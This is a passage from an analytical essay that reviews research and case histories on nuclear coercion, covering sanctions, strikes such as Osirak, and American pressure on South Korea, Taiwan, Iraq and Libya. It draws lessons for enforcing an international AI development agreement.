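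This resembles the case in the worked example where no penalty deters. Miller proposed giving Congress a say in nonproliferation deals from the start, so that it would be less likely to undermine them later. Miller also wanted sanctions relief to be quick and large enough to notice, and thought Washington should sometimes lift sanctions imposed over other disputes to get a nuclear deal.

Miller's sample ends in 2000, before the invasion of Iraq, the air campaign against Libya and the American withdrawal from the Iran deal. The deterrent effect Miller measured therefore comes from a period when governments had less reason to doubt American promises.

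### Programs that were already under way

*The Right Tool for the Job*, by political scientist Ariel Petrovics, directly tests whether pressure makes an existing nuclear weapons program grow. It follows states with such programs from 1945 to 2012. For each year, the dataset records whether a state faced sanctions, military threats or other policies, and whether it expanded or cut back its plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium the following year. The study can therefore detect threats that make things worse, which a simple count of successes would miss.

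States under nuclear sanctions expanded their plants in about 16 percent of years and cut back in 6 percent. States not under sanctions expanded in 14 percent of years and cut back in 9 percent. After a military threat, the share that expanded rose from 14 to 23 percent. Petrovics concluded that coercive policies are the most likely to backfire, and that lasting agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation work better.

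The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion about sanctions and threats. Once Petrovics controlled for other policies and for the period, neither had a statistically significant effect in either direction. The figure for military threats comes from only 26 country-years, which had six expansions, compared with about four expected at the usual rate.

Military confrontations had a clearer effect. They nearly doubled the odds that a state would expand its plants the next year, and nearly tripled the odds that it would cut them back. Force seems to destabilize a program rather than push it reliably in one direction. But the dataset records a confrontation in 706 of 954 country-years, so the category must include many incidents far milder than an air strike.

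The sample also appears to include established nuclear powers. Petrovics's main comparison contains 77 cutbacks, but the appendix lists only 45 for all countries other than the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, so at least 32 must come from those five. A US decision to close an old plutonium plant is weak evidence of how a country like North Korea responds to threats.

Concealment could distort the results too. A state that responds to pressure by moving its work to a secret site would appear unchanged until someone found the site. A dataset of AI projects based on known data centers would have the same problem.

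### Attacks on nuclear facilities

An attacker may be able to delay a program even if it cannot change the target's mind. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann (2011, *Attacking the Atom*) examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether each one delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They separated peacetime strikes from wartime raids.

Delay is hard to judge because nobody can observe when the target could have built a bomb without the attack. Physical damage is easier to establish. The table lists the main attacks that Fuhrmann describes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*.

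| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | British commandos | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | Raid failed |
| 1943 | Allied aircraft | The same plant | Production set back a few months |
| 1944 | Saboteurs | Ferry carrying heavy water out of Norway | Ferry sank |
| 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Reactor destroyed, wider effect disputed |
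| From 1984 | Iraq | Unfinished power plant at Bushehr, Iran | Varying damage in several raids |
| 1991 | United States | Many Iraqi nuclear sites | Heavy damage at some, others untouched |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant in Iraq | One enrichment method significantly curtailed |
| 2007 | Israel | Unfinished reactor at al Kibar, Syria | Heavy damage |

Kreps and Fuhrmann found that peacetime strikes delayed nuclear programs, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective because attackers missed their targets or did not know where the important ones were. In 1991 the United States controlled the air over Iraq but still left some facilities intact, partly because it did not know they existed or where they were.

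Even the modest success of peacetime strikes may overstate how well strikes work, because governments choose which programs to attack. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility whose loss would delay the rest of the program, and neither was close to a bomb. Governments also considered many attacks they never carried out. The United States considered striking China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994, but decided the military consequences would be too severe. India planned a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s but called it off. The strikes we can study were therefore mostly on easier targets, and the average delay would probably have been smaller if governments had attacked the harder ones too.

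According to Kreps and Fuhrmann, the strikes that delayed nuclear programs came well before the target was about to get a bomb, but such early strikes are also the hardest to justify under international law and so the most likely to bring condemnation. Governments enforcing an AI agreement would face the same problem. Bombing a half-built data center would be easier than stopping a finished system, but the attacker would have less evidence that the project was dangerous, and other governments might side with the victim.

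Kreps and Fuhrmann studied whether strikes delay a weapons program, not whether they make the target want the weapon more. Researchers have used experiments to separate an attack's effect on resolve from everything else that happens in a conflict.

### Experiments on whether threats provoke

Governments often respond to an attack with greater determination. The United States entered the Second World War after Pearl Harbor and invaded Afghanistan after September 11. But these cases alone cannot prove that the attacks increased American resolve, because the two sides may already have been heading for war, or the attack may have revealed how dangerous the enemy was. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) used a survey experiment to rule out such explanations in *Coercion and Provocation*.

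In February 2016 they recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about a dispute in which the United States claims the right to operate military planes in the East China Sea and China wants to restrict access. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of five versions:

- No incident took place.
- China shot down an American plane that was "trespassing", and the pilot died.
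- A Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one and hit it on the third pass, killing the pilot.
- A Chinese plane made the same dangerous passes, but narrowly avoided a collision.
- An American pilot died in a storm during a routine flight.

The participants then said how much military force the United States should use to assert its claims, and how much economic cost, how many American deaths and how much risk of war it should accept. Among those who read about no incident, 40 percent were willing to use force, compared with 64 percent of those who read about the shootdown. The share willing to accept at least a low risk of war with China rose from 42 to 58 percent, and the share willing to accept some American military deaths rose from 27 to 38 percent.

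People might also learn from a shootdown that China is more aggressive than they had thought, which would be a good reason to become more resolute. The two close-pass versions control for this, because the Chinese pilot behaves the same way in both and only chance decides whether anyone dies. Support for force was 46 percent after the near miss and 58 percent after the collision. The two groups had similar views of China's intentions and military strength, so new information about China probably does not explain the difference. Willingness to bear economic costs also rose, from 58 to 66 percent. Tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war rose by amounts that could be due to chance.

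The storm version tests whether people become more resolved simply to justify a loss. It did not increase resolve on any of the four measures, so a death strengthened resolve only when it happened in a confrontation with China. Participants who read about the shootdown or the collision put more weight on punishing China and honoring the dead pilot, and less on the risks of war. Dafoe and colleagues think concern for honor and reputation best explains these results.

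The experiment is good evidence that coercion can provoke people, and the shootdown resembles enforcement, since China was punishing a plane for crossing a line China had drawn. But the strongest effects followed a death. After the near miss, support for force was only six points higher than among people who read about no incident, a gap that could be chance with about 350 people in each group. Dafoe and colleagues did not test a warning of sanctions or a refusal to sell chips, so we cannot infer from their percentages how people would react to those.

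Dafoe and colleagues' review of historical cases suggests that acts provoke more when they are public, explicit, intentional, disrespectful and deadly, and when nobody apologizes. On this reasoning, bombing a staffed data center would be far more provocative than quietly withholding chip-making equipment. They say they have not worked out when provocation outweighs the ordinary fear of further harm.

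### From public anger to government policy

An AI project might need no public support, and a government could privately decide to continue or abandon it. Dafoe and colleagues give an example of restraint that resembles their scenario. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane, killing its pilot. President John F. Kennedy resisted commanders who wanted to strike back, and offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a deal that ended the crisis.

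Public anger can still narrow a government's choices, even in an authoritarian country. A pilot version of the East China Sea experiment in China produced results similar to the American ones. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) later used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment in China to study leaders who denounce foreign actions as provocations. They argue that if such leaders then fail to act tough, the public disapproves more strongly than it would have otherwise. A government that calls a chip ban a national humiliation may therefore find it harder to accept limits later.

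Chinese leaders also have ways to calm the public. *Can China Back Down?* reports a 2015 survey experiment in China by Quek and Johnston, which tested what leaders could say to make a concession in an imagined conflict with Japan easier to accept. Leaders might reduce public pressure by promising economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's image of itself as peaceful, or accepting United Nations mediation. Quek and Johnston also point to evidence that Chinese leaders may prefer to keep their options open in a crisis, which would give them a reason to avoid stirring up anger.

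The way a threat is delivered can therefore affect how hard it is to obey. Dafoe and colleagues note that governments often make coercive demands in private first, and that public demands are seldom explicit. The penalties in an AI agreement would have to be public for everyone to know them in advance, but members could still warn a violator privately and give it time to comply before accusing it in public. A private warning would let the violator stop without appearing to give in, but it would also allow time to hide evidence.

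## Cases where pressure worked: South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1970s, American officials privately warned South Korea and Taiwan, two allies that were secretly working toward nuclear weapons. Neither built a bomb. Much of the diplomatic record is now public, so we can see what the Americans threatened and how each government responded.

### South Korea and the French plant

In early 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division from South Korea, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops there. President Park Chung Hee, the country's military ruler, objected strongly. He already thought the Americans had reacted too cautiously to North Korean provocations in 1968 and 1969, and soon after the decision he started a secret weapons program called Project 890. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) traces what followed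 through declassified American documents.

A bomb program needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and plutonium can be separated chemically from used reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing. In May 1972 a delegation of South Korean scientists went to France to arrange to buy reprocessing technology, according to the chronology in the Wilson Center's *After Détente* (2011). Seoul later agreed to buy a small French plant, which it said was for training and research.

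In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defense planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. By November, aides to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had received a report that President Park Chung Hee had told Korean journalists about an order to build atomic bombs by 1977. American intelligence estimated that South Korea could have one by 1980.

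The United States began by cutting off supplies. Canada, which shared its concern, made joining the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty a condition of selling South Korea a reactor, and Seoul ratified the treaty in April 1975. Seoul also accepted that it needed American permission to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors. French officials did not mind losing the sale as long as someone repaid the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain, which had spent about $4 million.

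In August 1975 Ambassador Richard Sneider asked the South Korean government to cancel the French plant. His instructions allowed him to warn that Congress would otherwise block loans for South Korean reactors from the Export-Import Bank, a US government bank that finances American exports. He could also offer support for a reprocessing plant shared by several countries in the region. On September 8 Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shing-yong refused, arguing that Japan was doing the same and that cancellation would cost South Korea its credibility with France. Sneider replied that Seoul was endangering the loan for its second American-built power reactor, Kori-2, and perhaps all future American help with nuclear energy. Lho later refused again.

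Kissinger's advisers suspected that the South Koreans were partly bluffing. In a memo from about November 1975, published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, officials proposed threatening to withdraw the administration's request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2 if Seoul went ahead. On December 2 Kissinger approved stronger opposition, to be raised first with the prime minister and with Park only if necessary. Eight days later Ambassador Sneider warned the deputy prime minister of "very adverse implications", and by mid-January Sneider was reporting progress, according to cable summaries at the Wilson Center.

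Park ended the negotiations with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons program in December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008), which draws on South Korean foreign ministry files, also reports that Park dropped the plan in early 1976 because of strong American opposition.

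Hersman and Peters (2006), in *Nuclear U-Turns*, write that Kissinger's pressure on South Korea included a threat to withdraw all American forces, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the loan threat. The documents Burr collected for 1974 and 1975 mostly concern loans and nuclear cooperation, although records of some important meetings were still secret in 2017. On August 27, 1975, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told Park in a small private meeting that Washington attached extreme importance to the nonproliferation treaty, but also that President Gerald Ford's support for South Korea was unequivocal, according to the Wilson Center's *Memoranda of Conversations between James R. Schlesinger and Park Chung Hee* (1975). Censors removed much of the passage on nuclear matters, so it may have contained a harsher warning. State Department officials did connect the nuclear issue to the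 alliance, writing in another 1975 memo published by the National Security Archive that the plant could undermine American domestic support for the security relationship. Park probably understood this risk even if no American official told him about it.

The program did not end in 1976. Jimmy Carter had promised during that year's presidential campaign to withdraw all American ground troops and nuclear weapons from South Korea, and in March 1977 he announced that the withdrawal would go ahead. As Hersman and Peters recount, the South Koreans then restarted their weapons design work and began developing their own reprocessing and enrichment technology. In May the government declared that it would give up building a nuclear arsenal only if Carter reversed the decision. When he did so in 1978, the work slowed. Scientists continued small experiments with enriching uranium and separating plutonium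 until 1982, and in 2000 they used lasers to enrich a small amount of uranium to 77 percent.

### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan started its program in response to China's first nuclear test in 1964. Taiwan's leaders wanted the United States to attack the Chinese program, and when it did not, their defense ministry proposed a secret arsenal. By 1967 the ministry had a plan costing $140 million. The work took place at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which was officially civilian but shared fences and guards with a military laboratory, the Chungshan Institute. In 1968, as this work was getting under way, Taiwan joined the nonproliferation treaty as a state without nuclear weapons.

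In 1972 the CIA concluded that Taiwan intended to become able to build and test a nuclear bomb but was unlikely to have a usable one before 1978. Analysts doubted that Taiwan would test one, because a test might provoke China and alienate the United States. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes a cycle that began in 1973, in which foreign officials found something suspicious, Washington protested, and Taiwan made a promise.

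| Year | What aroused suspicion | What Taiwan promised, or Washington demanded |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Talks with Belgian and French firms about a reprocessing plant | Taiwan said it had dropped the idea |
| 1976 | A secret effort to acquire reprocessing technology | Taiwan promised to stop all activities related to reprocessing |
| 1977 | Contact with a Dutch firm about reprocessing, and an unmonitored exit from the reactor's fuel pond | Taiwan agreed to redirect its research toward nuclear power |
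| 1978 | Signs of secret uranium enrichment work | Taiwan denied any such work and any intention to develop a nuclear device |
| 1988 | A "hot cell", a shielded room for handling radioactive material | Washington demanded that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down its research reactor |

Ambassador Leonard Unger obtained the promise from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo in person in September 1976, and the cabinet repeated it in public. The promise was in doubt by January 1977, when the State Department learned that INER was in touch with the Dutch firm.

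The new Carter administration therefore stopped relying on pledges. In March 1977 it told Unger to demand that Taiwan put all its nuclear facilities under its cooperation agreement with the United States, suspend its Canadian-built research reactor, transfer its plutonium to the United States, and abandon any activity that might help it build a bomb. According to Hersman and Peters, Washington threatened to cut off all nuclear fuel, and hinted that it might freeze arms sales and that the security guarantee was at risk. Chiang accepted the demands in April. Taiwan suspended operations at the reactor and closed the "hot lab", which could have produced small quantities of plutonium.

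American experts returned in 1978 and found signs of enrichment work at the Chungshan Institute, so some of the weapons research may have moved next door after the crackdown on INER. The evidence is thin, because censors removed key passages, and an intelligence briefing later that year reported no sign of a weapons program. But the experts could not rule out similar work elsewhere. Chiang, angry at yet another protest, complained to Unger that the United States dealt with Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

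In 1979 the United States recognized the government in Beijing and ended its defense treaty with Taiwan. The law that replaced the treaty called threats to Taiwan a matter of grave concern but left the American commitment vague. That January, the American embassy reported that a senior official had told a defense symposium that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons and did not have to keep its promise strictly. Others there disagreed.

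Taiwan restarted its program in 1987. Hersman and Peters say it began building enrichment facilities, while Burr describes a hot cell, which suggests plutonium work. In January 1988 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of INER, defected to the United States, disappearing with family members while on vacation. Burr treats the disappearance as evidence that the CIA had recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear establishment. American officials soon visited INER and discovered the hot cell. Taiwan had not separated any plutonium there, but American intelligence officers thought it was one or two years from being able to build a weapon.

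Chiang, who had become president in 1978, died that month. Washington insisted that the new president, Lee Teng-hui, sign another memorandum renouncing nuclear weapons research, and Taiwan agreed to its demands.

### Why both governments gave way

South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for far more than trade. American troops and weapons protected them from neighbors that might invade, and American loans and fuel kept their nuclear power programs going. If they had kept pursuing a bomb despite American threats, they would have lost this support years before they had a weapon that might replace the protection. Hersman and Peters cite the political scientist Mitchell Reiss's point that South Korea would have been weaker against North Korea, at least in the short run, if the United States had ended the alliance in the mid-1970s.

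Washington also had help from its allies. South Korea was relying on France to sell it the plant, and Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. France was willing to cancel the sale, and one French official remarked that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales anyway. It is hard to know whether the loan threat would have been enough if France had been determined to sell. When the South Koreans resumed work in 1977, they tried to develop the technology themselves.

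The Americans made most of their threats in secret, which gave both governments room to retreat. Seoul had never admitted that the French plant had anything but a civilian purpose, so it could present cancellation as a decision about civilian nuclear power. Kissinger's advisers also kept a face-saving option in reserve, a moratorium that would have let Park postpone the plant instead of canceling it. When Taiwan suspended operations at its reactor in 1977, the explanation was routine maintenance, and only a few INER officials knew that this was a cover story. But the secrecy was imperfect. The dispute over the French plant had reached the press by late 1975, and *The Washington Post* reported on Taiwan's reprocessing in August 1976, before the September protest.

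Pressure also strengthened people inside each government who didn't want a bomb, or wanted something else more. In the July 1975 *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, two National Security Council staff members told Kissinger that even South Korean officials who favored weapons could probably be persuaded to defer reprocessing in order to get power reactors. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek's science adviser Wu Ta-you had tried to restrain the military's nuclear plans, according to another collection at the National Security Archive. Unger later urged Washington to help the "moderates" by giving sympathetic attention to a Taiwanese official negotiating over the island's first nuclear power reactor.

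### Hiding first, stopping after detection

Both programs began in secret before Washington had threatened either government, so the threats didn't turn open programs into hidden ones. Fear of the American reaction was probably one reason for the secrecy. Another was the risk that North Korea or China would attack if they learned of the work. The threats also failed to make the governments fully disclose their programs. Taiwan promised to stop in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and each time American officials found something new.

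Taiwan's concessions followed discoveries more closely than changes in the penalty. Taiwan had a great deal to lose from an American cutoff throughout the period, though arguably less after 1979, when the defense treaty had already ended. The findings of inspectors and informants were what changed from one round to the next. In the terms of the earlier worked example, Taiwan spent much of the period in the range where a government hides its project, and a higher chance of detection made hiding pointless.

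Even so, the pressure seems to have delayed Taiwan's program by at least a decade. In 1972 the CIA thought Taiwan might have a usable weapon by 1978, but in 1988 it was still a year or two away from one. Technical difficulties may explain part of the delay, but the reactor shutdown, the closure of the hot lab and the repeated inspections must explain much of it. Nothing suggests that either state tried harder for a bomb because of the threats. By the definition of backfire used here, American pressure did not backfire in either case.

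### Threats and reassurance

Scholars disagree about whether states give up nuclear weapons because an ally reassures them or because it threatens them. On the reassurance view, a state that trusts its protector doesn't need a bomb. Gene Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), argues from the history of West Germany between 1954 and 1969 that guarantees may not be enough. West Germany had a formal treaty, American nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of American troops on its soil, yet its leaders were still interested in a bomb. An insecure ally can never be sure that its protector will stay. In *Article Review 50* (2016), Miller cites Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

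Gerzhoy's answer is for the protector to threaten to abandon an ally that continues its program and promise to maintain or increase its protection if the ally stops. How well this works depends on how much the ally relies on the protector militarily.

South Korea fits this account well. Schlesinger gave Park both a warning and a commitment when they met, and Park abandoned the French plant within five months. The program restarted when Carter weakened the commitment and slowed when he restored it. Taiwan fits less well. It resumed its program after losing its treaty, but only eight years later, in 1987, and its reasons remain unclear.

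Hersman and Peters think fear of an American withdrawal led South Korea and Taiwan to seek nuclear weapons, and American pressure led them to stop. Threatening abandonment is therefore dangerous, since it can confirm the fear that started the program. In 1975, State Department officials worried that Kissinger was holding back because he didn't want to put undue pressure on an ally that already doubted the United States. Lodal and Elliott warned that stopping the French plant would not remove South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a bomb.

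In a review, Miller praises Gerzhoy's theory but asks why allies start programs at all if they can foresee the coercion. They may hope to keep the work secret, or they may want a bargaining chip. Miller's own explanation for West Germany is that it may not have expected such pressure, since American threats were not yet credible. The bargaining explanation fits South Korea in 1977, when the government openly linked its restraint to American troops staying. Carter had other reasons to keep them there, but Seoul got what it wanted, which might encourage another ally to try the same.

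### What a rival would not accept

The methods that worked on South Korea and Taiwan depended on their unusual relationship with the United States. American experts inspected Taiwan's laboratories almost every year in the late 1970s, told its scientists what research to do, and could take away its plutonium. Burr contrasts this influence with Washington's inability to redirect the Indian and Pakistani nuclear programs. China would not let American officials reorganize its AI laboratories, and it has no American protection to lose.

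Some smaller countries are in a position closer to South Korea's in 1975. If a government that relied on American troops and imported chips built a data center that exceeded the limits of an AI agreement, Washington could privately threaten to withdraw the troops and cut off the chips, offer access to permitted computing, and let the government announce a change of plan. Taiwan would be harder to pressure today because the United States relies on it for advanced chips.

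Even a dependent ally may resent a rule that others don't have to follow. South Korean officials repeatedly pointed out that Japan was buying a much larger reprocessing plant from the French without American objections. Sneider concluded that this difference in treatment was a major obstacle. An AI agreement that let American and Chinese inspectors veto other countries' medium-sized training runs, as the MIRI draft does, could draw the same complaint.

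## Iraq and Libya, and what other states learned from them

South Korea and Taiwan stopped pursuing nuclear weapons under pressure from an ally that protected them. Iraq and Libya had no such protection to lose, and they faced bombing, broad sanctions and, in Iraq's case, invasion. Neither got a nuclear weapon. By the end of 2011, an American-led army had overthrown Saddam Hussein, and rebels with Western air support had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials were by then presenting Libya as proof that a government should not disarm.

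### Iraq before and after the Osirak raid

In the mid-1970s Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could make enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it Osirak, a research reactor much less suited to making plutonium. Iraq belonged to the nonproliferation treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would visit the site, and French technicians would work there. Israel did not trust these arrangements. On June 7, 1981, after diplomacy and sabotage had failed, eight Israeli jets destroyed the unfinished reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. President Bill Clinton later called the raid "a really good thing" (Fields, *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*).

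Iraqi sources that came to light later support the opposite view. Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but a decade later the country was close to having a weapon.

From 1978 on, Saddam repeatedly told aides in private meetings that Iraq needed a nuclear bomb to confront Israel, Bennett Ramberg writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. But Iraq had no organized effort to build one. Saddam had jailed two of the country's leading nuclear scientists, and the war with Iran was using up its money. Ramberg quotes Braut-Hegghammer, who called the work at this stage "both directionless and disorganized".

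Three months after the raid, Saddam released one of the two scientists, the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who eventually ran the program. Saddam told Jafar that Iraq could not hold off Israel without a deterrent, according to Reiter's 2005 article *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures are rough and come partly from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whose reliability other Iraqi insiders and former weapons inspectors dispute. +972 Magazine's *Don’t believe Bibi* quotes a lower figure of 5,000 people from the journalist Bob Woodward. Even that would be about a twelvefold increase, if both counts cover the same kind of staff.

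Iraq also hid the program. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the nonproliferation treaty so that inspectors could confirm Osirak was in ruins while the real work went on elsewhere. The Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse their buildings and hide the heat they gave off.

Without a reactor to make plutonium, the scientists turned to enriching uranium, which meant mastering several unfamiliar technologies. They made little progress for six years. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be, and by 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*). None of them dared to tell him. They blamed the delay on an agency run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, and Saddam responded by putting Kamil in charge of them. Kamil ignored a rule against seeking foreign help and bought equipment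 from Germany and other countries.

By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, and plans for 1,000 more. Jafar estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait.

### Did the raid buy time?

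Defenders of the raid point out that Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense Reiter considers the best argued, says that losing Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium, which proved too hard. Reiter replies that Osirak would not have produced a bomb either. Estimates of how much plutonium it could have made vary widely. The table lists those Reiter collected, with the time each implies for making 5 kilograms, about the minimum for even the most sophisticated bomb design.

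| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | 2 to 3 months |

All of these time estimates assume that nobody noticed. To make enough plutonium for one weapon, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians and probably cameras. The work would also have used up extra fuel, which only France supplied and could have withheld. By 1991 Iraq still had not solved several bomb-design problems that would have delayed a plutonium bomb as well as a uranium one.

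Braut-Hegghammer later gave another reason to doubt that the raid stopped a bomb. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, she wrote that Iraq wanted Osirak for the know-how it would need if it ever got a better reactor that nobody inspected. The raid did deprive Iraq of that training.

Reiter's argument about inspections is convincing, but it doesn't settle what Saddam would have done once he saw that he could not use Osirak for a bomb. Reiter accepts that Saddam might have started a secret program anyway, and thinks the raid made him do so sooner. There is good reason to think he would have tried. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki 2011) found that he wanted nuclear weapons mainly for offense, hoping that nuclear deterrence between Iraq and Israel would let him fight a conventional war. An Israeli promise to leave his reactor alone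 would not have removed that ambition.

By Jafar's estimate, the secret program needed 12 or 13 years to produce material for its first bomb. If Saddam had started it in 1985 without the raid, and it had moved at the same pace, the material would have been ready in about 1997. The raid therefore probably brought an Iraqi bomb closer, unless Saddam would have started the same effort in 1981 anyway. Iraq's program is the clearest case so far of an attack leading to both concealment and hardening, and it also shows that a determined government can waste years on a project it has to hide.

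According to a summary by Carpenter and Grufman (2011) in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don’t have to*, Braut-Hegghammer warns against using Iraq to predict what would happen elsewhere. The policy brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with hardly any nuclear industry may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that can already make its own bomb material may speed up. Ramberg cites Syria, whose reactor Israel destroyed in a 2007 bombing, as a state that lacked the skills to start again.

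Osirak was a declared site with foreigners inside it, and the MIRI draft agreement would gather AI computing clusters at similar sites. A government that bombed one because it distrusted the inspections would destroy the part of its rival's program that outsiders could watch. A rival with good engineers and hidden chips could continue elsewhere, although replacing thousands of advanced chips might be harder than building centrifuges was for Iraq.

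### The inspectors and the invasion

The war over Kuwait ended Iraq's program, but the bombing left parts of the secret enrichment effort intact. UN inspectors later found and dismantled the rest. They could do this because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in, an advantage inspectors rarely have.

The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, saying that it still had weapons of mass destruction, but found none. According to *Iraq versus the United States*, a study based on captured Iraqi records, Iraq had been willing to concede most American demands and chose to fight when it was clear that Washington would accept nothing less than regime change. The United States had punished a state that no longer had a weapons program, though Saddam's obstruction of inspectors had made this hard to see. Another government could conclude either that he should have been more open or that openness would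 only have made the invasion easier.

### Libya's secret program and the 2003 agreement

Gaddafi sought a nuclear weapon from his first year in power. He tried to buy one from China, then approached Pakistan and India, and all three refused. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Libya's own scientists spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges and produced none. She adds that staff left expensive equipment in its boxes because they feared the unsteady power supply would ruin it, and that sand clogged the research reactor's pipes.

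*Who "Won" Libya?*, a 2005 study by Jentleson and Whytock, divides American pressure on Libya into three periods. In the 1980s President Ronald Reagan used sanctions and, in April 1986, air strikes that also hit Gaddafi's family compound. Reagan's official aim was to change Libya's behavior, but the underlying aim was to get rid of Gaddafi. The strikes strengthened Gaddafi against his rivals at home, and he retaliated with a series of terrorist attacks. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and killed 270 people.

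Pressure on Libya in the 1990s was broader but had a narrower aim. The United States and Britain demanded that Libya hand over two suspects in the Lockerbie bombing, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions in 1992. Threats of force also had some effect, though not always the intended one. When Gaddafi feared an American attack on his chemical weapons plant at Rabta, he suspended production there and claimed that the plant had burned down. Libya completed a second plant elsewhere in 1992, and reports described a third, underground, where an American threat stopped work in 1996. In 1995, Libya secretly decided to revive its nuclear program, and it turned to the black-market network of A.Q. Khan, the leader of Pakistan's bomb program.

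In April 1999 Libya handed over the two Lockerbie suspects for trial in the Netherlands, and the Security Council suspended its sanctions. Secret talks with American and British officials began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programs. The Americans put Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted and partly because they saw no urgent weapons threat. They broke off the talks in 2000 because they feared leaks during the presidential campaign, and resumed them in late 2001.

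Libya kept buying in the meantime. It ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges in 2000, and about a year later the Khan network supplied it with a blueprint for a bomb. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, carrying centrifuge equipment to Libya. Libya soon let American and British experts into its laboratories and weapons sites. On December 19 it announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs and its longer-range missiles.

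### Force or diplomacy

President George W. Bush's administration credited the invasion of Iraq with Libya's decision to disarm. Vice President Dick Cheney pointed out that Gaddafi came forward days after American soldiers captured Saddam. Indyk replied that Libya had offered to disarm four years before the war, and Bush's deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, said the capture had nothing to do with the decision.

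Jentleson and Whytock think American force was a factor but probably not the most important one. The war may have "accelerated" a decision Gaddafi was already moving toward, but it also tied down American troops, which could have made him feel safer. They give more weight to sanctions. American companies had built much of Libya's oil industry, and without American parts its engineers had to search junkyards for replacements. By 1998 Gaddafi had sided with officials who wanted foreign investment. The Libyans also learned from the *BBC China* how much foreign intelligence services knew.

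Neither account easily explains Libya's purchases in 2000 and 2001. If Gaddafi had already decided to disarm in 1999, he didn't need 10,000 centrifuges or a bomb design, although he may have wanted them to trade away. It seems more likely that he kept open the options of disarming and building a bomb in secret until the seizure of the shipment made the secret option useless. Taiwan similarly made its largest concessions after a discovery.

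The contrast between the 1980s and the years after 1999 is the best evidence for Jentleson and Whytock's claim that the aim of a threat matters as much as its strength. Libya repeatedly asked for reassurance that the Americans and British wanted a change of policy, not of regime, including just before the final deal. But this is only one country, and oil prices, Islamist opposition and Libya's foreign relations also changed over those two decades, so nobody can separate the effect of the reassurance from the rest.

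### What Libya got for disarming

The first rewards came quickly. In 2004 the United States reopened a diplomatic office in Tripoli, let Americans travel to Libya and lifted most of its remaining sanctions, but it kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

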